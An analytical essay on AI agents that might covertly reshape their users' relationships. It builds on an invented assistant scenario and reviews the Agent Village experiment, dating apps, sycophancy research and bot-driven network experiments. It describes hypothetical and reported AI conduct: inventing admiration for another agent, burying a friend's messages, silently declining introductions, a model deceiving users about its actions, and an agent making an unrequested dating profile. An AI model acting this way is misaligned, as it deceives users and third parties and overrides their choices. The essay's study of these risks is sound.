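# AI agents that covertly rearrange the relationships of the people they serve

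## What does it mean for an AI agent to rearrange people's relationships?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone over time, for example by sending messages, booking events or negotiating with other people's agents. This work can affect the user's relationships even if nobody intends it to, since software that manages a person's calendar affects whom that person sees. An agent could also deliberately draw its user closer to some people and away from others, without telling anyone, because it has concluded that the user would be better off. No study of exactly this behaviour seems to exist. The evidence comes from similar cases, such as experiments that change who is linked to whom in a group, and is useful only to the extent that those cases resemble what an agent would do.

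### Six things an assistant might do

In an invented example, Nadia has moved to a new city, and an assistant handles her mail, calendar and messages. The assistant concludes from these that she would be happier seeing more of Tom, a colleague, and less of Ruth, an old friend who borrows money. Nadia has not asked for its opinion on either of them. It could now do any of the following.

1. It suggests Tom openly. It tells Nadia that she might enjoy an evening with him, explains why it thinks so, and leaves the matter with her.
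2. It books her into an event that Tom is attending and does not say why it picked that one.
3. It tells Tom's agent that Nadia admires him. She has never said so.
4. It lets Ruth's messages sink in the inbox. It deletes nothing, but the messages end up where Nadia seldom looks.
5. It tells Nadia a fact about Ruth. The fact is true, and the assistant selected it from many others because it will cool the friendship.
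6. Someone offers to introduce Nadia to a new person. The assistant declines on her behalf and never mentions it.

The cases are numbered only for reference, not in order of seriousness. People who agree about one case may well disagree about another.

Nadia is the assistant's principal, the person whose instructions it should follow and whose interests it should serve. Ruth is a third party, someone the assistant affects but does not serve. Tom is also a third party to Nadia's assistant, but he is the principal of his own agent, and Nadia is a third party to that agent. In Case 6, the third parties include the person who offered the introduction and the person Nadia will now not meet.

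What makes the assistant an agent, and more than a chatbot with opinions about Ruth, is that it can act. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, count a system as an agent if it can take in its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Their example is a user who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The assistant fetches a list of offers, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges the transfer of the cancellation fees. Getting Nadia a better social life could follow the same pattern, with a broad aim at the top and a string of small steps underneath that she never inspects. The difference is that the old phone contract is not a person. (The same authors use "third party" for the developer of the system, whose goals may differ from the user's. That is a real concern, but a separate one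 from Ruth's.)

A tie is a relationship between two people, such as friendship, acquaintance or working together. Much recent worry about AI and relationships is instead about the bond between a person and the machine. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask when users come to feel that they have a relationship with an AI system, and they borrow three marks of a close relationship from social psychology. Each side's behaviour affects how things turn out for the other, the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one side's place, and the interactions form a continuous series in which the past shapes what comes next. These marks also show what an assistant can affect in a tie between two humans. Continuity depends on small contacts, and for Nadia and Ruth, who now live in different cities, nearly all of these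 pass through the software. The second mark implies that an extra evening with Tom does not replace an evening's talk with Ruth, even if the assistant counts both as time spent with friends.

### Three levers

An agent in this position has three things it can move: who meets, who knows what about whom, and who trusts whom.

The first lever, control over who meets, is crude and strong. People who never come into contact cannot become friends, and friends who stop hearing from each other tend to drift apart, even if nobody has changed their mind about anything. The booking in case 2 uses this lever, as do the sunken messages and the declined introduction, if "meeting" includes staying in touch by text.

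The second way an assistant can rearrange relationships is through the information it gives people. In case 3 the assistant invents a remark to tell Tom, and in case 5 it picks a true one to tell Nadia. Only the first is a lie, but both change what one person believes about another, and in both the assistant chose the belief for its effect.

Trust is harder for an agent to change than the other two, because no message or calendar entry sets it directly. The agent has to change trust by changing those two. Suppose Tom's agent falsely tells him that Nadia admires him. Tom is a little warmer to her at work, and Nadia likes this and is warmer in return. A month later she may well admire him, which would make the agent's report roughly accurate. With Ruth, the same loop reduces trust. She writes to Nadia, gets no answer, and writes less. When Nadia finally thinks of her, she finds only two short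 messages, which look as if Ruth has lost interest.

| Case | Main lever | What the assistant keeps from Nadia | What the other person does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests Tom | Who meets | Nothing | That software proposed the evening |
| 2. Books the event | Who meets | Why it chose this event | That the meeting was no accident |
| 3. Reports admiration | Who knows what | That it sent the message | That Nadia never said it |
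| 4. Sinks the messages | Who meets | That it ranks Ruth low, and why | Why no reply comes |
| 5. Selects a fact | Who knows what | Why this fact, and what it left out | That Nadia has heard it, and from whom |
| 6. Declines for her | Who meets | That anyone offered | That Nadia never saw the offer |

Covert arranging means changing who meets, knows or trusts whom while hiding from the people affected that one is doing it, or why. Case 2 counts because the reason is hidden, even though Nadia can see the event in her calendar. In case 6 the whole episode is hidden, which leaves her worse off because she can ask about an odd calendar entry but not about an introduction she has never heard of.

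Hiding something also takes more than not mentioning it. In case 1, Tom doesn't know that an assistant put his name forward, but people often suggest friends to each other without telling the friend, and hardly anyone would call that concealment. As a rough test, an assistant is hiding something if it would dodge a direct question about what it did, but not if it would answer truthfully. The test is imperfect, as case 6 shows, and it doesn't settle whether a given piece of arranging is also manipulation, which roughly means influence that works around a person's judgement.

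The sunken messages are the hardest case to classify, because sorting mail is the assistant's job and some messages have to come last. Ken Liu's story *The Perfect Match* (2012), published in Lightspeed, describes a similar case. A technology company called Centillion notices that some of its users prefer neighbours of their own race, and it orders housing listings accordingly. It pushes some listings far down the list without hiding any, and since race is one of hundreds of factors in the ranking formula, nobody can prove what the formula is doing. Over the years the city becomes segregated. Liu's company is fictional, but the same problem of proof arises here. If Ruth's messages sink, a log entry of "low priority" could come from an assistant that is trying to separate her from Nadia or from one that has correctly noticed that Nadia answers her boss first.

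### What sets the subject apart

Persuasion works on what someone thinks. The persuader offers a reason, or at least an appeal, and the listener can weigh it, argue back or walk off. Case 1 is ordinary persuasion. Case 5 comes close, since Nadia gets a real fact and decides for herself what to make of it, but she can't weigh the facts she wasn't given. In case 2, the assistant makes no argument and instead changes Nadia's surroundings. She goes to the event, falls into conversation with Tom and finds that she likes him, and each of those steps is her own.

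This kind of influence is hard to resist. A person can learn to distrust a sales pitch, but it is much harder to guard against being put in a room with the right people. The difficulty is easier to see when the arranger is hostile. Spicer's *The AI Computer as Therapist* discusses Bruce Sterling's 1998 story "Maneki Neko", in which AI programs run a network of favours by directing strangers to do small kindnesses for each other. An American prosecutor breaks up a similar network, and the programs retaliate. Her letters go missing, old women with walkers get in her way when she is in a hurry, and she is sent free pizzas of a kind she doesn't like. No one threatens her or tries to change her mind, and she has no evidence that would stand up in court.

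The subject is also distinctive because changing a relationship affects the other person in it. If an assistant quietly gets Nadia to drink less coffee, the effects fall mostly on Nadia. If it gets her to see less of Ruth, Ruth loses a friend because of an assessment she never saw, made by a system that does not work for her, and she will probably blame Nadia. In case 3, Tom may start to make plans based on an admiration that does not exist. Even the open suggestion in case 1 has some effect on other people, because Nadia's evenings with Tom take up time she could have spent with them.

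Fraud also works by rearranging relationships. A romance swindler builds trust with invented feelings, which on the surface resembles case 3, but does so to get the victim's money. Many systems that companies build to maximise engagement, meaning the time and attention people give to a product, also influence who hears from whom. By assumption, Nadia's assistant is trying to make her life go better, not to get her money or attention. This makes the cases difficult, because objectors have to find something wrong other than a bad motive, and defenders have to explain why a good motive is enough.

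A lot depends on the assumption that the agent is pursuing a good end, and in practice that assumption would often be shaky. One problem is mixed motives. Liu's assistant, Tilly, picks its user's girlfriends, briefs him before each date and prompts him through an earpiece when the conversation flags. It also has a coupon for nearly everything it recommends, and its maker makes its money from advertising. A user could not easily tell which suggestions were for his own good, and the company might not be able to either. A simpler problem is error. Nadia's assistant knows Ruth from written messages, which clearly record requests for money but almost nothing of the twenty years the two women have spent sitting in each other's kitchens. Even a sincere assistant may therefore have a badly skewed picture of the friendship.

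None of this requires a strange or malicious design. Gabriel and colleagues argue that agents should do more than satisfy short-term preferences, and that relationships with them should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. They also want agents to complement human relationships rather than replace them. Most people would accept all of that. But an agent designed to support flourishing has a reason to form a view about Ruth, and if it is also designed to respect autonomy, it has a reason to keep that view to itself or raise it openly. In the six cases, these two aims favor different actions.

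Some researchers think it would be good for agents to work on human ties. Hamada and Kanai (2022), in *AI Agents for Facilitating Social Interactions and Wellbeing*, observed that most wellbeing software treats people one at a time, although relationships are among the things that matter most to wellbeing. They suggested that an agent could study the mood of a whole group and speak to all its members, or study the links between particular members and approach one of them, much as a good chair asks someone's friend to draw them into the discussion. They also pointed to network interventions in public health, which they describe as "intensifying, deleting, and transferring social ties". Nadia's assistant proposes to intensify one tie and delete another. They could cite little evidence for AI systems. The nearest example was a chatbot called Sunny, which sent positive messages to groups of four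 and had positive effects on wellbeing. Their position on ethics leaves most of the hard questions open, but they held that interventions which corrupt autonomy in groups should not be permissible, and that some changes to social connections may be acceptable in one group and not in another.

### Matchmakers, human and fictional

People have long rearranged each other's relationships. The heroine of Austen's *Emma* boasts of her governess's marriage that "I made the match myself". Her friend Mr Knightley replies that she made a lucky guess. Emma answers that there is something between doing nothing and doing everything, since she promoted the man's visits, gave little encouragements and smoothed over small matters. A calendar assistant could do much the same. Neither can prove the other wrong, because nobody knows what the couple would have done if left alone. Later, Emma's friend Harriet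 receives a proposal from a farmer. Emma says she will not advise her, but then tells her that, as a general rule, a woman in doubt ought to refuse, and helps to write every sentence of the refusal. She means well throughout, but by the end she accuses herself of having "with unpardonable arrogance proposed to arrange every body's destiny".

In Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" (2015), a search engine that has become conscious tries to help people in secret. Bob is the closeted gay pastor of a very conservative church. The AI is sure that he would be happier out of the closet, so, as Spicer recounts, it steers him towards men in the online personal ads who might know him. One does recognise him, and talks him into telling his wife. Bob ends up in Iowa with a more liberal church and a boyfriend. The plan worked because the man happened to be kind, which the AI had not arranged. It fails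 to help Bethany, who spends donated money on shoes, and in a passage that King quotes in *Kindness Constructed in Technology* it wishes she would let it run her life "for a week". It eventually finds secret help too unreliable and decides to set up a dating service. The AI never had permission to read anyone's accounts. Nadia's assistant has her permission, as commercial assistants now have their users' permission, but she gave it so that someone would deal with the mail.

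## What can agents and assistants already do to people's relationships?

In June 2026, a few hundred people at Edge Esmeralda could use agents with much the same job as Nadia's. Edge Esmeralda is a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, a small Californian town, where people from technology, science and the arts live and eat together. Its organiser, Edge City, ran the experiment with the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI. Anyone who stayed for more than a day could claim a personal agent, and participants ended up with 239. The organisers told everyone that the agents would look for people they ought to meet, but it was much harder to see the details of what each agent did.

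### The Agent Village

Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) helped to run the experiment they describe in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. The organisers gave each participant an agent with its own memory that worked for that person alone, instead of using a single central AI. People wrote to their agents through the messaging app Telegram. An agent could read the village calendar, recommend talks, sign its user up for them and search the village's shared documents. According to Edge City's guide for participants, *What Can My Agent Do?*, the agent would send a message at about eight each morning with the day's programme and some people worth meeting.

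A company called Index Network built the part that made introductions. It stored what participants told their agents they were looking for, such as a cofounder, advice on moving house or a life partner. The organisers were most interested in wishes that people hold but never mention, because asking takes effort or feels exposing. About 4% of the wishes touched on sensitive matters such as grief or spiritual searching. Others were more mundane, such as finding a new home for an 85-pound dog.

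When one person's wish seemed to fit another person, their agents negotiated first. An agent could explain why the match made sense, ask a question, suggest a different reason for meeting, demand evidence for a claim, refuse or accept. The two people heard about the match only if both agents accepted it, and then decided whether to start talking. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, although the organisers had not suggested it.

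Participants expressed 505 wishes, from which the system identified 9,688 possible connections. The agents held 11,593 negotiating sessions and showed people 572 suggestions. In 147 cases, both people accepted and began to chat. Most negotiations (82%) ended within two exchanges, and nearly all of these must have produced no suggestion, given how few suggestions people were shown. Even when a connection went ahead, the median negotiation took only 4.9 seconds, but a median of 20 hours passed between the system finding the match and the second person accepting it.

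The participants made the final decision on the 572 suggestions they saw, but software dropped the other 9,116 possible connections without showing them to anyone. Most of those were probably poor matches, and nobody could have read through them all. Still, choosing which 6% of possible meetings to mention gave the software a great deal of control over who met. An agent that misunderstood its user could have rejected a good match in a few seconds without either person knowing. Index Network later concluded that Telegram was the wrong tool, and it is now building an interface where people can see what their agents are doing for them.

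How such a system chooses also depends on what its makers reward. In an older description of Index Network's *Discovery Protocol*, competing agents stake tokens on the matches they recommend. They earn a reward if both people accept and lose their stake otherwise. Kosters and colleagues don't mention stakes in the village. Where the rule applies, it favours introductions that people will accept, which may not be the ones they are glad of a year later.

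Some of the introductions pleased people. One suggestion led two participants to discover that they shared a very obscure hobby, and two others who met by chance in a dinner queue found that their agents had already told them about each other. Agents also spread information. One user told an agent that a trip to the coast would be nice, and the agent passed this on to other people's agents. Someone who heard about the plan that way eventually posted it to the main group, and the trip got its own group chat without the first user having to ask anyone.

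The agents also caused problems. One early tester praised the setup but reported that the agent had invented a summary of who they were. Agents attributed ideas to users who had never had them. These errors are worse than a wrong dinner time, because other agents use this information to decide whom to turn away. Vendrov's schedule overflowed. A single talk brought him four or five meeting requests, which were a chore to fit in. The agents also used up the shared credits that paid for the AI models, although each was only doing its job for its own user.

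The biggest gap in the results is what happened to the relationships. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda's organisers predicted in print that people with active agents would make more casual connections than people with dormant ones, and that participants would hand over logistics much sooner than relationships. They planned surveys at the start and the end, and wrote that the harder question was whether the new connections would "turn into anything beyond a polite exchange". Kosters and colleagues give no such comparison, and they list the usefulness of agent-led introductions among the questions for a future experiment. The results therefore show that 147 conversations began, but not how many led to a friendship, or how many would have happened anyway among people who shared meals for a month.

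### Matchmakers and ghostwriters

Dating companies have been the fastest to sell introductions by AI. On the app Known, a user talks to an AI voice for about 15 minutes about upbringing, personality and past relationships. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) follows one customer, Marie Lansley, who received a match some weeks later with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay the US$15 it would have cost to meet him.

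The written summary makes this close to case 1, where the assistant suggests Tom and explains why. Lansley could read the reason and disagree with it. But the summary gives only the reason the app disclosed, and a company that charges per meeting has a financial reason to encourage meetings. Tinder's Chemistry feature also suggests profiles to suit a user's interests, and Hinge offers AI conversation starters.

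Most people who use AI for dating use a general chatbot to draft messages and interpret the ones they receive, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). This affects what each person believes about the other, and the recipient usually can't tell that a message was written with AI. Carey Gaynes, a dating coach quoted in the report, objected, "You're using a voice that isn't yours." Daters' opinions vary a lot. A 22-year-old student said she would not reply to someone she knew was sending AI-written messages, while a 27-year-old would rather receive an AI-written farewell than hear nothing.

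CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) covers a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that three in four profiles on the apps were AI, although the service advertised itself as fully human. Unlike Nadia's assistant, the studio deceived people for money, but the case shows that software can keep feigning personal interest well enough for a business to depend on it.

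### Agents with access to the accounts

The personal agents that went on sale in 2026 can see far more than a dating app, which sees only what people do on it. OpenAI launched one called Dots in September. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a Dot works around the clock on its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and gradually learns its user's tastes and ways of thinking. In December, OpenAI extended Dots to a cheaper subscription and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a Dot spots a clash in the schedule for a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. This is useful, and it also changes which volunteers spend time together.

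The journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot soon after the launch. It turned down a radio programme's request because of a clash with his calendar and drafted an email to a lawyer, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). In case 6, an agent declines an invitation for someone and never mentions it. Newton's Dot declined one, but he clearly knew about it. An agent might also misreport what it has done. OpenAI had just scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about its actions, and assured customers that Dots ran on an earlier, better-behaved model.

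Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money from a restaurant dinner with Tom but not from a long phone call with Ruth. There is no evidence that Muse favours dinners, though a user would struggle to tell if it did.

The closest case to an agent arranging someone's love life without being asked involves OpenClaw, a free tool that people run on their own computers. Once its owner has connected it, it can manage calendars, write emails and send WhatsApp messages, among other things (Fortune, 2026). Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their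 owners, and began screening candidates. Luo was looking for love, but he had not asked for this, and he felt that the profile didn't show who he really was. He had no matches at the time of the report.

A vague instruction is a simpler explanation for the dating profile than the agent deciding that Luo needed a girlfriend. "Join other platforms" could cover a dating site, and nothing in the report suggests that the agent had formed any view about Luo's happiness or tried to hide the profile from him. The episode does show that an agent can start acting on a person's relationships when the person thought they had asked for something else.

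A second MoltMatch profile shows how easily reports of what agents did can become exaggerated. It used photographs of June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no agent and did not use dating apps. An incident database entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), attributes the use of her photographs to the AI. But an academic consulted by reporters thought that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures. Either way, nobody had asked Chong for permission, and the profile had become the third most popular on the site.

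Agents have also entered conversations between friends. Leonardo Borges built an agent called Liv, gave it a phone number and put it into his WhatsApp and Signal group chats for two months. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) draws on that experience and on interviews with twelve group members. In one chat, a friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react to it. She also did not realise that the photo might be kept in a memory store that belonged to Borges alone. The paper's main argument is that agreeing to have an agent in the chat is different from agreeing to let it process everything people post there. The evidence comes from one man's friends and an agent he made himself, so it is weak evidence of how common such reactions are. But Nadia's assistant would hold the same kind of material about Ruth, who never agreed to any of it.

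### Effects that nobody planned

Software can also change relationships even when the aim isn't to make an introduction or handle a message. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an early demonstration involving the suggested replies that email and messaging apps show under an incoming message. The researchers had 219 pairs of online workers chat for about seven minutes about a policy question. They randomly chose who would see Google's suggested replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. This let the researchers separate the effect of using the suggestions from the effect of being suspected of using them.

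When people used more suggested replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But when people believed that their partner was using the suggestions, they rated the partner as less cooperative and more domineering. Their suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations gloomier than positive suggestions or Google's own did. The difference almost vanished when the researchers left out the suggested messages themselves.

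Whoever writes the suggestions can therefore make two people warmer or cooler towards each other without either of them noticing. The people in these experiments were strangers who never had to speak again, and the suggestions were far cruder than the messages current models write. People are still suspicious of AI help with messages, though, and *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and wellbeing, links this to the feeling that the other person has outsourced the effort, especially in emotional messages. An assistant meant to bring people together through its messages thus has some reason not to disclose its part in them.

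Advice can damage a relationship more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had ruled against the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

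The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, each person imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Flattery made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Their willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% (about half a point on a seven-point scale) in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after the flattering reply, compared with 75% after the critical one. Whether they thought the reply came from a human or an AI made no difference to these effects.

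Every participant got either approval or disapproval, because people tended to take "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been with no advice. The real-conflict experiment also recorded only what people intended to do, not whether they made up. A secondary finding was that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. So if Nadia complains to her assistant about Ruth's borrowing, an agreeable answer could make her less inclined to ring Ruth and sort it out, even if the assistant has no opinion about the friendship and no plan for it.

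People also use chatbots for much more than a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic when it came out. An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user might come away with false beliefs, adopt the AI's value judgements in place of their own, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one point of a human's on a four-point scale.

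Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A moderate case can be fairly ordinary, such as a user who keeps asking what to do about important decisions. When the AI fed false beliefs, they were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

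In one group of summarised conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In another, after hearing only the user's side, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Some users ended relationships on this advice. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About one in 5,500 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values.

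That figure is probably too low, since it counts only users who expressed regret in the same conversation. The 8% is harder to interpret because the researchers saw the conversations but not the relationships, and a user whose partner really was abusive may have been right to leave. None of this was covert, since the users asked for verdicts and scripts, often repeatedly. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A company that trains its assistant on that approval may end up with one that pushes people away from their friends, even if nobody wanted that.

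### How much of this Nadia's assistant could do today

All six of the things that Nadia's assistant might do are within reach of current agents. What people have actually observed is much patchier.

| Case | What an agent needs | Closest thing observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests Tom | Some knowledge of both people | The real thing, in the Agent Village and on Known |
| 2. Books the event | Access to the calendar | Village agents signed people up for talks, with no known hidden social aim |
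| 3. Reports admiration | A channel to Tom's agent | Village agents credited users with invented ideas, apparently by mistake |
| 4. Sinks the messages | Control of the inbox | No report of an agent doing this to a friend |
| 5. Selects a fact | Access to information about Ruth | Chatbots condemned partners on one-sided accounts, when users asked |
| 6. Declines for her | Authority to reply | Village agents ended thousands of negotiations that their users never saw |

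Only the open suggestion in case 1 has been observed in full. The actions in the other cases exist in some form, but no agent has been documented hiding what it was doing to a person's relationships in the belief that the person would be better off. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this never happens, especially for the sunken messages, which are hard to tell from ordinary sorting.

Of the five cases, Case 6 comes closest to covert rearrangement. The village's residents knew that their agents were turning people away, but they couldn't see the individual refusals. Whether those refusals count as hidden depends on whether an agent would have truthfully told a resident who asked whom it had turned away. Kosters and colleagues do not report that anyone asked.

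## Can software make a group cooperate by changing who is linked to whom?

The Agent Village had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how its introductions affected the village as a whole. Researchers can study that sort of question with online games, though only in a much simpler setting. They divide strangers into similar groups, give each group different software that influences who is linked to whom, and count how many people cooperate. In two large sets of experiments, software kept cooperation high, while cooperation collapsed in groups without it. Offering links at random helped less, and some other ways of changing links had no benefit or reduced cooperation.

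### How the game works

Each player is linked to some of the others, called neighbours. In every round, a player either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs the player $0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour $0.10. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing.

A player with four neighbours who all cooperate receives $0.40 from them, whatever the player does. Cooperating in return costs $0.20, so a cooperator ends the round $0.20 up, while a defector keeps the full $0.40. More generally, a player with *k* neighbours, *c* of whom cooperate, earns 0.10*c* − 0.05*k* by cooperating and 0.10*c* by defecting. Defecting always earns more in that round, but if everyone defects, nobody earns anything.

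Now suppose one of the four neighbours starts to defect. The cooperating player receives $0.30 and pays $0.20, which leaves $0.10. If the player cuts the link to the defector, the payment falls to $0.15 and the player keeps $0.15, but the defector loses $0.10 a round. Together the two are $0.05 a round worse off than before the cut, because the player was paying $0.05 to give the defector $0.10. Cutting off defectors therefore makes a group poorer unless it also changes how people behave afterwards.

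### Bots that help people drop defectors

For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people online and put them in 64 groups of 16. Each person started with links to about four others. They played 30 rounds for real money, without knowing when the game would end. After each round, the game picked 5% of all pairs and let one person in each pair decide alone whether to break the pair's link or, if there was none, form one. That person could see whether the other had just cooperated or defected.

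In most groups, the researchers added 16 bots, simple programs that played as members of the group, and linked one to each person. They did not tell participants about the bots. In some groups, the bots only played. In others, each bot also offered its human neighbour an extra chance to make or break a link with another person, which the neighbour could ignore. The kind of offer varied between groups.

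| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

When the bots introduced people to cooperators instead of helping them drop defectors, cooperation fell about as far as it did with no bots. The bots made these introductions for everyone, including people who had just defected. Cooperation also declined much as usual when the bots tried to set a good example by only cooperating or by playing tit-for-tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the neighbour's last choice.

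Each condition had only eight groups, and the groups that could drop defectors happened to start below the average of 68.2%, so some of their 19-point rise may just be a return towards that average. But they ended at more than twice the level of the groups without bots, a gap far too big for their low start to explain.

These groups lost links at first, then formed new ones, and by the last round they had about as many as the groups without bots. Cooperators became linked mainly to each other and gradually earned more than defectors. Shirado and Christakis describe the process as a form of "decentralized ostracism", since no authority excludes anyone and each person drops a neighbour. In a later talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025), Shirado called the programs "defriending bots".

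The researchers also tested whether the effect depended on secrecy. In eight further groups, they told people about the bots, marked which neighbours were bots and showed which offers came from them. Cooperation still rose, which is good evidence that the bots didn't need to be hidden, at least in this game. But the researchers tested this only with the bots that helped people to drop defectors, and those offers were easy to judge. A player could see that a neighbour had just taken money and given none, which is a reason to cut the link whoever suggests it.

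A last experiment put a single bot with five links into each of eight groups. If one of its neighbours defected, the bot dropped that person and linked itself to a cooperator. If a neighbour cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that link. If a neighbour and all of that neighbour's neighbours cooperated, it offered an introduction to another cooperator. The single bot raised cooperation well above the level in groups without bots. As the game went on, more than half of its interventions were introductions, the same kind of offer that had failed when 16 bots made it to everyone from the start. The bot also moved to the edge of the network, while the people kept cooperating with one another.

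### A planner trained on simulated people

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a neural network to find its own rules. The groups again had 16 people, and the costs and benefits were the same, but the game lasted 15 rounds. The network acted as a "social planner" outside the group and could see every link and everyone's latest choice. After each round it recommended links to make or break, and the players accepted or refused.

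The planner learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. Its reward combined the money players had with the quality of its recommendations. Learning this way takes far more games than people could play, so the planner practised on simulated players for up to 50 million rounds. Each simulated player's choices depended on its own general willingness to cooperate, how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. The researchers set the strength of the neighbours' influence from the behaviour of real people in the comparison groups. They trained 30 copies of the planner, which ended up with similar strategies, and chose one to test on 208 people.

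Cooperation in those groups rose over the game and reached 77.7%. It fell to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed, to 57.0% with random suggestions, and to 61.2% with a planner that followed Shirado and Christakis's approach of separating cooperators from defectors. That approach had raised cooperation in their own experiment. The two versions were not identical, and the newer games were half as long, but the difference in results is a reason not to assume that separating people reliably raises cooperation.

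The planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators. It never recommended a link between two defectors and advised cutting every such link it found. It proposed many links between cooperators and defectors early in the game, then increasingly advised cutting them. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to link to a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four.

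This produced a network with a well-connected core in which 97% of people cooperated. Most people at the edge were defectors, but they typically still had a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. McKee and colleagues call the approach conciliatory.

A neural network's strategy can be hard to interpret, and the pattern the researchers saw might not have been what made it work. So they turned the pattern into a simple rule that used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, if a cooperator and a defector were linked, the probability of recommending a cut was 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 224 new participants, the rule worked about as well as the neural network.

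The number of links alone does not seem to explain the cooperation in the planner's groups. Cooperation declined when the researchers tested two other planners, one that produced about as many links as the original but ignored what people had chosen, and one that aimed for as many links as possible. Under the second, it fell faster than in groups whose links never changed.

| Planner | Participants | Cooperation over the game |
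|---|---|---|
| None (fixed links) | 176 | Fell to 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 208 | Fell to 57.0% |
| Separates cooperators from defectors | 176 | Fell to 61.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 208 | Rose to 77.7% |
| Simple rule copied from it | 224 | Rose about as much |
| As many links as the trained planner, ignoring choices | 192 | Fell |
| As many links as possible | 208 | Fell steeply |

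### Why introducing defectors failed in one study and worked in the other

Both studies tried linking defectors to cooperators, and Shirado and Christakis's data suggest why this failed in theirs. People were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely to when more of those neighbours cooperated. These two effects largely cancel out for a defector who gains a cooperating neighbour. The cooperator, however, gains a neighbour who defects, and so becomes less likely to cooperate. The bots kept making such introductions and never helped anyone cut a link.

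McKee and colleagues' planner also cut links, especially those between defectors. This left a defector with few neighbours, most of them cooperators, which is when people are most likely to cooperate. The cooperators in the core had so many links to each other that one defector made less difference. If a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours gains a defector, the share of cooperators among their neighbours falls from 100% to 80%, and their earnings fall from $0.20 to $0.15 a round. With ten cooperating neighbours, the share falls only to 91%, and earnings fall from $0.50 to $0.45. Timing may also have mattered, since the planner made most of its introductions early and protected cooperators later. The experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most, because the simple rule copied all of them together.

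Consent may be another part of the explanation. In Shirado and Christakis's game, a defector who received an offer could form the link without asking the cooperator. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,462 players in an older version of the game, where a new link needed both people's agreement. Defectors accepted 84% to 90% of offers to link to a cooperator, but cooperators accepted about a fifth of offers to link to a defector. If the same rule had applied to the bots' introductions, cooperators would probably have refused most of the defectors they were introduced to, and cooperation might not have collapsed. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though the Agent Village did require both people to accept.

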